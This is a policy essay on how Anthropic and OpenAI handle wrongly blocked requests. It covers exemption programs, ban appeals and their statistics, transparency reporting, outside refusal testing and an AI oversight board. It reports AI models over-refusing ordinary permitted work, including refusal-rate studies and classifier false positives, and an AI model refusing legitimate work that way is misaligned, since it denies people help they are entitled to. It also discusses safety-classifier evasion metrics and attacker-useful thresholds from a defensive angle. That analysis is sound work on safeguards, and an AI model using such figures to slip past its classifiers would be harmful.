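An established company can easily supply the proof required for the Red Team tier. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

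Approval covers work on the user's own systems and independent bug-hunting within the rules of a company's reward programme. A firm that wants to use its approval for client work must apply again for each service. Everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

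Decisions under the old single-level version could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person security publication, reported approval three hours and 27 minutes after applying for access to study a computer worm. That speed is good for an honest researcher, but it probably also means that the checks were light.

If Anthropic turns down an application, the applicant can reapply after seven days. The company recommends this if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Reapplying is not an appeal, because Anthropic doesn't promise to reconsider the first decision, explain it or give the new application to a different reviewer, though it may well be faster than one.

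It also can't help when an applicant is refused for something it cannot change. In October, Anthropic listed general reasons why an organisation might not qualify, including its main line of business, the legal environment where it operates, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company refused on such grounds gains nothing by sending a better certificate. By December Anthropic had dropped the list from the page, so a new applicant would find it harder to guess whether to try again.

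Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It does not describe a separate way to contest a withdrawal.

### What happened to the appeal form?

In mid-2026 the programme allowed appeals. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and that approved users might still be blocked by mistake. Anyone affected could submit a "report or appeal form".

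The October and December versions of the page no longer mentioned the form, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic closed it. In early September the company was still offering something similar to people it had approved. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a recipient made public, Anthropic links to a "false positive escalation form" and promises that staff will review the specific block. This is close to a proper misclassification appeal, although the email doesn't include a promise to reply.

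On the December page, Anthropic acknowledges that approved users are still sometimes blocked by mistake. It advises them to ask an administrator whether their access is switched on, then check that their work falls within the tier. If the access is on and the work is within the tier, the page offers no further step. Older users may still have the September link, but new users can't find it.

Users without approval have even less recourse. If they think their blocked work is legitimate, they can apply for an adjustment under the programme through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. The security researcher Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reproduces a block message that sent him to the same form. Anthropic approved him a few days later.

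This means a user who wants to challenge a misclassification has to apply for an exemption. That worked for Helton, who does security work. But to correct Anthropic's mistake, a programmer whose ordinary code looks like an attack would have to verify his identity, describe security work he doesn't do and accept data retention.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It has two main levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval, covers more specialised work. Blue does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, so Blue users must switch to another model to get fewer refusals.

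Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations instead fill in a form, pass a business check by the verification company Persona and then wait for OpenAI to check their eligibility and suitability.

In June, OpenAI said it also considered an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. A hobbyist who wants to test her own home network might be trustworthy and still score badly on this criterion. OpenAI may be rationing a scarce permission, which is defensible, but a refusal on that ground doesn't mean OpenAI found anything wrong with her.

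An applicant refused in August could not contest the result, as OpenAI stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November, an applicant could try again if the verification screen offered another attempt. Support staff still cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

An applicant who isn't told why he was refused can't tell a software fault from a judgement about himself. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Persona had accepted his identity but OpenAI's page kept telling him he couldn't be verified or was ineligible. A colleague on the same team had got through after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug, possibly caused by his first applying through the form for organisations by mistake. A staff member replied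 that nobody could override or explain the result, but later moved the matter to a private support ticket. The researcher's account is unconfirmed.

OpenAI has confirmed one technical fault in its verification process. It fixed the fault, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised and told the users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. One of them wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that he had held access for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and was found ineligible. Support told him it couldn't restore the earlier result. The refusal may have been correct if OpenAI had wrongly approved him the first time, but he had relied on the access and deserved at least an explanation.

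If OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive request from an approved user, the user can send Support the request's ID and a short description of the task. As with Anthropic's September form, people who already have an exemption can report a misclassification most easily.

### Exemptions for biologists

The pharmacologist can't use the Cyber Verification Program to lift her biology blocks, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A security engineer with the program's highest tier would still meet the same blocks.

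Anthropic's biology scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is much less open. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 in September, it expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon", and it later reported enrolling its first participants. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, citing Anthropic's documents, describes the program as invite-only. Anthropic hasn't published tiers, evidence requirements or target times comparable to those for cybersecurity. An applicant therefore can't prepare a case, and someone who is never invited has no refusal to contest.

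Anthropic has given some users more limited ways to contest a block or seek an exemption. When it offered grants for research on rare diseases, with applications open until 2 August, it said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions", which gave those developers a reason to ask. For an older model, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* told programmers to contact support about a wrong block or an exemption. But that model's filter was much narrower, so far fewer scientists needed an exemption.

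Anthropic has some good reasons to move more slowly here. A security tester can show a contract authorising her to attack a particular system, and the system's owner can confirm it, but research on a toxin has no owner who can authorise it in the same way. The nearest equivalents are approval from a university biosafety committee or a government licence, and much computer-based drug design needs neither. This explains a small pilot, but not why Anthropic couldn't tell scientists what evidence it will eventually want.

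### Appeals against bans

The most developed appeals are for actions taken against accounts. Users Anthropic has banned can log in and fill in a form to have the Safeguards team investigate. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member in good standing can also request a review. According to its help page, OpenAI puts an appeal link in emails announcing warnings, suspensions and closures, and asks the user to say why the decision was wrong.

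Anthropic publishes the results twice a year. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), two later editions of the same report, and, for the second half of 2025, the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
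| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026, while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous. One faulty detection system that caught thousands of innocent users could also have caused the jump. The totals don't show which explanation is right. The success rate for someone banned over a biology question could also be very different from the overall rate.

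An account appeal can still fail in the same way as a misread request. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter called tanwe wrote that OpenAI had closed his account after he used ChatGPT to screen résumés that mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI rejected his appeal with what he took to be a form letter and told him it would consider no more requests. After he complained in public, a member of staff opened a support ticket. If his description is accurate, a person who read one of the conversations could have quickly seen the mistake. He needed no exemption from the rules on hacking, because he had never asked for help with it.

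Developers can also correct mistakes without waiting for appeals. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended some users and restored all their accounts within about three hours, according to a copy of its status notice, Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). When one faulty system causes many wrong decisions, correcting them together is much better than making each user appeal. But a bulk correction can miss people. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a member of OpenAI's staff suggested that a user who was still locked out after a mass suspension might have had his appeal processed before the wider fix. After finding such a fault, a developer should also reopen the appeals it has already rejected.

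### Which challenge does each route answer?

| Route | Misclassification | Exemption | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback button | The user can report it, with no promised reply | No | Reports may influence later changes |
| Cyber Verification Program | No, unless the user qualifies for an exemption anyway | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's September escalation form | Yes, for approved users | No | No |
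| Daybreak application | No | Yes, but Support can't override a refusal | No |
| OpenAI Support, for a blocked request | Yes, chiefly for approved users | No | No |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | No | Yes, by invitation | No |
| Appeal against a ban or warning | Yes, for the alleged violation | No | No |

Most of the effort has gone into exemptions rather than appeals, which makes sense because vetting people discourages attackers from applying and spares the developer thousands of separate reviews. For a professional who is blocked many times a week, an exemption is also much more useful than winning one appeal at a time.

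Vetted access leaves out trustworthy people who are hard to verify. Even a skilled independent tester can get only Defense Access from Anthropic. A new firm may not have been registered for the required year. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Only an owner or administrator of an organisation's account can apply for it to join Anthropic's programme. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. In mid-2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for access to do defensive work and learned in the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* that only enterprise teams could have it.

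It also leaves out people who don't need special status, such as the recruiter or the programmer with odd-looking code. A developer could offer them a few misclassification appeals a year without an identity check, limited to subjects where a wrong release would do modest damage. The reviewer would decide only whether the rule covers the request. In the most dangerous parts of biology, the developer could still require an identity check.

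Users have no formal way to challenge a rule, although developers do change their rules. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives on Fable 5.1, partly because the company decided to let the model search for software vulnerabilities. That change helped every user, including those who had never complained, but nobody blocked under the old rule could have demanded it, or demanded a reason if Anthropic had refused.

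Yet a rule challenge is the safest of the three to hear. The developer doesn't have to release the blocked answer to the person who complains, so it doesn't matter whether that person is an attacker. The developer could accept written objections from anyone, group them by subject and publish a reasoned reply to the most common ones. The pharmacologist could then argue that blocking all molecular design is too broad, even without an employer, a certificate or an invitation.

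## What can be counted and reported?

The pharmacologist may object that blocking all molecular design is too broad, but she knows only about her own blocked requests. To argue the point well, she would need to know how many other researchers the rule stops and how much danger it prevents, and only the developer has those figures. Platforms faced similar demands for evidence and began to publish transparency reports.

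### What platforms count

Removals are the easiest thing to count, but the totals are hard to interpret. When YouTube's removals roughly doubled in spring 2020, the total alone couldn't show whether users were posting more videos that broke the rules or its moderation software was making more mistakes. Appeals and reversals reveal some mistakes, but only those that users contest.

Some platforms also report prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. The company draws a random sample of views, has people check the content, and works out the percentage. In late 2020 Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Prevalence is more informative than a removal count because it measures what enforcement missed, and a company can't improve it by deleting harmless posts. It still depends on the company's definition of hate speech.

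The equivalent for an AI developer would be the share of answered requests that were harmful, which is very hard to estimate by random sampling. In the earlier invented example, the classifier let through 5 harmful requests among about 9.8 million answered ones. If staff read 10,000 of the answered requests at random, they would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 4.4 million.

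The developer could improve its chances of finding harmful requests that the classifier missed by mainly sampling requests that it almost blocked. But a well-disguised request may get a very low score and rarely turn up in such a sample. So the developer also has to write its own harmful requests and count how many the classifier catches. The accuracy of that measurement depends on how well the developer guesses what real attackers would write.

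### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act supplements periodic reports with records of individual decisions. Since September 2023, the European Commission has run a public database to which online platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of the database, describes it as a new kind of transparency because outsiders can analyse something close to raw data instead of relying on companies' own totals.

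*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million records from eight large social media platforms over the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million decisions a day. It also compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, especially X's, and the platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure. These problems arose partly because the database's form didn't fit everything the platforms had to report.

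*Automated Transparency* reached a similar conclusion from 131 million statements submitted in November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but problems with compliance, because the format gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose. If two companies classify the same kind of removal differently, a comparison of their totals reflects their reporting choices more than their moderation.

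Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have become better at using it since. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) is more recent but much smaller. It assessed the format and 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. A language model did the coding, and the author checked it. Every published statement identifies the platform and records whether the decision was automated. But only 5 of the 25 had "no" for the item on whether the content was illegal, so readers would have trouble telling whether the other 20 involved illegal posts or posts that merely broke a company's rules. The paper did not examine the notices users received, which may have been more informative.

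An AI developer could publish a similar record of each block, leaving out the user's request. The pharmacologist's entry might give the month, the ground for the block, the version of the rules, the fallback model and whether she complained. Researchers could use such records to see whether blocks rose after a rule changed. They couldn't tell whether a particular block was right, and they couldn't compare companies if developers defined "biology" differently.

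### What AI developers report

Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans are among the more detailed enforcement figures published by an AI developer. The totals don't separate bans by reason, and they exclude blocks and fallbacks. Anthropic's report under the Digital Services Act also doesn't cover the protections built into its models, including some classifiers. The pharmacologist can therefore find out how many accounts Anthropic banned, but not how many users had a biology question sent to a weaker model.

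Even the totals are difficult to compare over time. The edition for the first half of 2025 describes bans for violating the usage policy. The next edition (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions the consumer and commercial terms and the policy on supported regions. If Anthropic also changed what it counted, some of the rise from 690,000 bans to 1.45 million came from the broader definition.

Better detection can have the same effect. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. The report for the first half mentions only a system that matches uploads against known images, while the report for the second half also mentions classifiers. The eightfold increase therefore doesn't show that eight times as many people were uploading such material.

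None of these figures is an error rate. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned bans in about 3% of appeals, which came to about 0.1% of all bans. The first percentage covers only people who appealed, and using the second as an error rate would assume that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly banned. Reviewers could get a better estimate by re-examining a random sample of bans. If they checked 1,000 and found 30 mistakes, the error rate would be about 3%, and very probably between 2% and 4%. The same method would work for blocked requests if reviewers separately recorded whether the classifier misread the rule and whether the user seemed harmless.

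*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the 17-point drop exaggerates how much more secretive the same companies became, because both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and several had become stricter.

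The Index used to have indicators for whether developers justified their enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. The 2025 edition replaced those indicators with ones on enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy, so a company can now get full marks for its acceptable-use policy without offering appeals.

Anthropic scored five out of five in that category. Stanford CRFM's scoresheet shows that the company's three totals for bans, appeals and reversals were enough to earn the point for enforcement statistics, although the Index's example of a good disclosure separates violations by type. Meta scored two out of five. Since every company earned the points for describing permitted users and uses, Meta must have received nothing for enforcement statistics on its AI model, even though it has published such figures about Facebook for years. Its model was openly downloadable, which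 makes enforcement much harder to count.

The scoresheet also gives Anthropic no point for summarising user feedback, because the company told the assessors it was "unable to provide a summary". This gap is more serious for blocked users, since the feedback button is the main way most of them can report a mistake. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a count of complaints by broad subject.

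Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their safety measures worked, and none of the 13 companies did so in a way that outsiders could reproduce. That is a fair criticism for most subjects, but the Index's reproducibility standard requires public code and prompts, so a developer that met it for biological weapons would have to publish a collection of dangerous questions.

### What does the 85% figure show?

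Anthropic's August figure of an 85% fall in biology fallbacks came from its own tests across its products. Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

In the main text of the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many requests it tested, where they came from or how many fell back before the change. It also doesn't report what share of harmful requests either classifier caught, any results for disguised requests or any outside check. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

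The earlier invented example shows why these omissions matter. Cutting its 200,093 blocks by 85% would leave about 30,014. The table compares a new classifier that still catches 95 harmful requests with one that catches only 50.

| | Old classifier | New, catches 95 | New, catches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 200,093 | 30,014 | 30,014 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 199,998 | 29,919 | 29,964 |
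| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Fall in blocks | – | 85% | 85% |

In the last column, ten times as many harmful requests get an answer, but the headline figure is the same. Harmful requests made up about 0.05% of the original blocks, so they have almost no effect on the total. Even a classifier that caught none of them could produce an 85% fall in blocks. None of this suggests that Anthropic's safeguards got worse. Its statement that it checked is some evidence that they didn't, but the 85% figure can't support that statement.

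A developer could fill this gap by running the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of harmful requests and reporting how many each one caught. A hundred requests would be more than enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 50%. To distinguish reliably between 95% and 94%, the developer would need about 8,000 requests per classifier if each ran on a different set, and fewer if both ran on the same one.

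The 85% is also an average over all biology fallbacks, and percentages like this depend heavily on the denominator. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures could be correct, since each has a different denominator. The pharmacologist would learn far more from the rate for people who regularly ask about biology than from any of them.

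Companies should also separate improvements in accuracy from changes in the rules. The 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 reflected both, so it doesn't mean the classifier became 60% better at applying a fixed rule. To separate the two, Anthropic could have reviewers label one set of requests under both the old rule and the new one.

### Which figures are safe to publish?

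A useful test is whether an attacker could learn anything from a figure that he couldn't learn from his own blocked requests. Most totals pass easily. The sorting below is a proposal, and the details would depend on the service.

| Figure | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and fallbacks for each ground, as a share of requests and of users | Everyone | A total over millions of requests doesn't show which wording gets through |
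| Mistaken blocks in a random sample, by published subject | Everyone | The developer has already described these subjects |
| Appeals, reversals and waiting times | Everyone | They describe the reviewers' work, not the classifier's weaknesses |
| Applications for verified access, with approvals and refusals | Everyone, with small groups combined | Exact figures for a tiny group could identify an applicant |
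| Share of harmful test requests caught | Everyone, as a rounded figure for a retired classifier | An exact current figure helps an attacker estimate how many attempts he needs |
| Blocks on each subject over time | Everyone, every six months | A sudden weekly drop could reveal a faulty update before the developer repairs it |
| Accounts under investigation for weapons research | Everyone, after a delay and as a range | An attacker could work out whether the developer had noticed him |
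| Serious failures of the safeguards | Everyone, after the repair | An early report could help others exploit the same failure |
| Success rate of each method of disguising a request | Trusted reviewer | It would rank the best methods for an attacker |
| Harmful test requests and the model's answers | Trusted reviewer | Some are dangerous in themselves, and publication would spoil the test |
| Number of suspicious requests before the developer acts | Trusted reviewer | An attacker could stop just short of it |

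The figure for accounts under investigation needs the most care because, unlike a block, an investigation may be secret. Suppose a developer publishes a weekly count that is usually about 3. An attacker opens 20 accounts, uses them to ask suspicious questions, and sees the count rise to 23. He now knows the developer has noticed all of them. If the developer instead published only a half-yearly range, a year late, it would hardly help him.

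Anthropic already reports some sensitive numbers as ranges. For 2024, it reported "0-99" US national security demands for user data, affecting 0 to 99 accounts. It publishes these figures after a one-year delay. Readers can't tell from the range whether there were any demands, but they can rule out thousands. A similar range for weapons investigations would let readers distinguish a handful of suspects from a widespread problem.

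Verified access is easier to count. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report, to one significant figure, how many academic, commercial, non-profit and government users had special access to their models. Only Amazon and IBM answered adequately. If Anthropic published such figures for its biology programme, a scientist working alone could at least see whether the programme had ever admitted anyone like her.

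Companies can also overstate the need for secrecy. In the Stanford CRFM scoresheet, Anthropic gives two main reasons for not committing to disclose security incidents. Disclosure could reveal its weak points to attackers, and its security leaders would have to spend time answering "frantic customers". The first reason justifies waiting until the company has fixed the weakness. The second is an inconvenience that would come with disclosing almost any bad news.

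Confidential auditors from outside the company still have to check the figures that can't be made public. They could also check the published ones. Otherwise a developer could raise its published catch rate by making the secret test easier, and readers would have no way to notice.

### Testing models from outside

Outsiders can send requests to a model and count the refusals, so they don't have to rely entirely on the developer's figures. The Oversight Board used this method to test how ten commercial models handle political speech, including models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in July 2026. It asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world, and used Freedom House ratings to separate countries that permit such criticism from those that restrict it.

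On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The queries came from an Australian address and went mostly to US servers, so the user's local laws can't explain the gap. When the Board asked whether people should support or protest against particular governments, refusal rates did not differ significantly. But the models that answered were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the legal and physical risks.

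The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine whether the gap comes from the training data, deliberate rules or a mixture of causes. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's commercial services, so a separate filter might have caused some refusals, as in Mittal's study. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Meta had no role in the research, although it funds the Board, which tested one of its models.

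Repeated tests can help show whether a developer has quietly changed its rules, which a one-off test can't do. Every two weeks, Dai and colleagues ask models to repeat Wikipedia pages. Across the 3,121 pages tested, average refusal rates in 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of all pages but 31% of those on subjects that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the pages on those subjects.

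Some of the most striking changes are based on very few pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, but each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase was probably from two refused pages to six. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% when it refused two pages.

Outside testers also need to repeat their prompts, because a single attempt can mislead. Dai and colleagues reran several of the prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1. The model refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. If the chance of refusal stays at 75%, two single attempts will give different results about 38% of the time, and the developer will seem to have changed its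 policy when it hasn't. The reruns did support the finding that refusals on abortion had increased.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a refusal. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. The system recognised most refusals by stock phrases, and the published rates left out cases where a model changed or shortened the text without saying so. GPT-5 did this more often, so its 1.2% refusal rate probably understates how often it failed to do what the user asked.

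Similar tests could measure mistaken blocks in biology. A society of toxicologists could write 3,000 questions that its members agree are harmless and send them to a model before and after an update. If the rate of mistaken blocks fell from 2% to 0.3%, roughly as in the invented example, the testers would see about 60 blocks before the update and about 9 after it. That would be a decent independent check on a claim like Anthropic's 85%. Anthropic's software interface also identifies the system responsible for a block, so the testers wouldn't have to search the responses for apologetic phrases.

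Outsiders can't safely measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses. They would have to write such requests themselves, and every miss would give them an answer the classifier was meant to block. Asking the model to repeat a page the tester already has wouldn't solve this, because a classifier might allow a copied encyclopaedia article on anthrax and still flag a request for practical help, or do the reverse.

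Publishing the results is also riskier in biology. Dai and colleagues' website shows the response to each page, which lets a journalist check a claim about political censorship. A similar site for virology questions would show attackers which questions the classifier blocks and which it allows, without their having to risk their accounts to find out. Testers should therefore publish rates by broad subject and show the individual questions only to the developer and other trusted researchers.

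## Could a body like Meta's Oversight Board review hazard rules?

Outside testers could show that a developer blocks too many harmless biology questions, but they couldn't force the developer to answer them. Meta's Oversight Board can force Meta to reverse some of its decisions about posts, and several board members now argue that AI companies should accept a similar check.

### How the Board works

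Facebook announced the Board in 2018, amid outrage over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's role in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It has about 20 members from around the world. Current and former Meta employees can't serve, nor can current employees' spouses, and Meta can't fire a member. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes.

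A user who has run out of appeals inside Meta can ask the Board to hear the case, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts very few and looks for those that raise a problem many other users share. It considers the post, Meta's explanation and public comments, then publishes its decision and reasons.

Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, explained its method in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). The Board first asks whether Meta applied its own rule correctly, which is the question in a misclassification appeal. It then asks whether the rule itself is compatible with international human rights law. A Facebook user can therefore challenge a rule as well as a mistake, which a blocked Claude user has no formal way to do.

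Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on whether a post stays up, unless that would break the law. It can reject the Board's advice about rules and penalties, but it must respond publicly. In 2023 the Board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened to have his opponents beaten. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta complied, although Yoshino recalls worrying that Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts, but Meta declined.

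### What does the 75% figure count?

By mid-2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. An April report, *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, called the decisions "a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives" and noted that they can take months. Even with only two million requests, the Board would have decided about 1 in 10,000.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the Board's creation from inside Facebook, thinks this criticism is misguided. She told the podcast that many of the disputed decisions are plain errors that Meta is happy to reverse. Yoshino gave the example of a picture of a curtain with a caption that in effect told transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's rules clearly banned the post, so the ruling settled no difficult question. The more useful question was why Meta's moderators had missed a coded message,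 and the Board could address that only through recommendations.

Yoshino believes the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings, and the Board's numbers support this view. The Board asked Meta to let people explain the context of a post when they appeal. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta received more than 7 million appeals over hateful conduct removals in February 2024, and that 80% of those appealing added context. This one recommendation therefore affected over 5 million appeals in a month, although the figure doesn't show how many succeeded because of the added context.

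The Board's best-known statistic is that Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations, but sources describe that figure differently. The five-year report describes the recommendations as implemented. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, write that Meta adopted them "either whole or in part", and the April report describes Meta as agreeing to at least some changes. Under the looser descriptions, a recommendation could count as a success even if Meta accepted a small part of it and rejected the rest.

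The percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a clearer error message counts as much as publishing the list of banned groups, which Meta refused to do. The Board may also favor recommendations it expects Meta to accept, which would raise the percentage without giving the Board more influence.

Some of Meta's most important decisions don't affect the figure, because Meta didn't ask the Board for a recommendation that it could then reject. In January 2025, for example, Meta began dismantling its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on immigration and gender identity without the Board's input. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others wanted the members to resign together.

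In the most developed criticism, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) argues that the Board tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations but not whether they improve users' experience or protect their rights.

The five-year report does include some measurements of effects. During protests in Iran, the Board persuaded Meta to allow the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which it translated in that context as "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", the number of daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

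These figures are better evidence than a count of adopted recommendations. But events in Iran or elsewhere could have caused some of the increase, and the figures don't show whether any of the additional posts did harm. That omission would matter more for hazard rules. If a board persuaded Anthropic to answer 29% more virology questions, the board would need to know whether the new answers had helped any attackers.

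### Can Meta stop paying?

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the budget significantly and signalled more cuts, and staff expected layoffs. One option under discussion was to break with Meta and then have the Board's trust set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

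The following month, Meta promised enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, announced the agreement in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, and CNA reported the $13 million figure in *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, so the new amount is less than half of one year's funding at that rate. The trust may already have held other money for 2028.

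*Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites Engadget's reporting that Meta had not yet transferred all of the 2028 money because talks about the Board's future were continuing. The renewal therefore gives the Board more time but does not settle what happens after 2028.

An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid in, but the Board still depends on Meta for any further funding, and its members know this. The Board has criticised the company anyway, accusing it in April 2025 of making its fact-checking and moderation changes "hastily". The later budget cuts are weak evidence of retaliation, because Meta was also looking for savings to pay for its AI infrastructure.

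The Board is also expensive. Tolomia reports that Meta has given the Board over $280 million in total, or up to $1.4 million for each of its 200 decisions. That figure overstates the cost of a decision, since the money also pays for recommendations and some of it may be unspent. Even so, a similar board for AI couldn't handle ordinary complaints. Meta's Board has decided about 40 cases a year, and at that rate it would need about 5,000 years to review the 200,093 blocks in the earlier invented example.

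### The case for an AI board

Yoshino and his fellow Board member Ronaldo Lemos think AI companies should set up independent bodies anyway, before a disaster forces them to. They accept that AI needs legislation, but expect it to arrive too slowly to keep up with the technology. Their proposed body would have three main features:

- Its members would be independent of the company and come from many parts of the world.
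- It would judge the company by standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, such as international human rights law.
- It would publish its decisions and explain how it reached them, and the company would have to respond in public.

Some proposed safeguards for a body that reviews hazard rules draw on the experience of Meta's Oversight Board. The company should not be able to take back the body's funding, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for good cause. The body should also have a duty to take up matters within its remit, so that it can't ignore a difficult subject.

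Their article credits Anthropic with doing more than many competitors but wants it to go further. It also cites a criticism by another member, Suzanne Nossel, that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. The constitution has some influence on Claude's behaviour through training, but Nossel's point is that users can't enforce it against the company. Even an enforceable version might not help someone blocked by a biology classifier, because the classifier follows its own rules.

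Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* that the human rights approach to social media posts is "equally applicable" to what chatbots write. They want users to be able to object to false, hateful or harmful answers, get a reply and reach a human when the harm is severe. These complaints are about answers a chatbot gave, whereas the pharmacologist's is about one she didn't get. A review body that heard only complaints about harmful output would tend to push a developer towards more blocking.

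The Board also has some new experience with account closures, a problem that AI developers share. Until recently it reviewed posts, not account closures. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced the Board's first review of how Meta disables accounts, and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported in June that the Board had raised "serious questions" about due process. Millions of people have lost accounts with Anthropic, so this work may transfer to AI developers more easily than rulings about war photographs or protest slogans.

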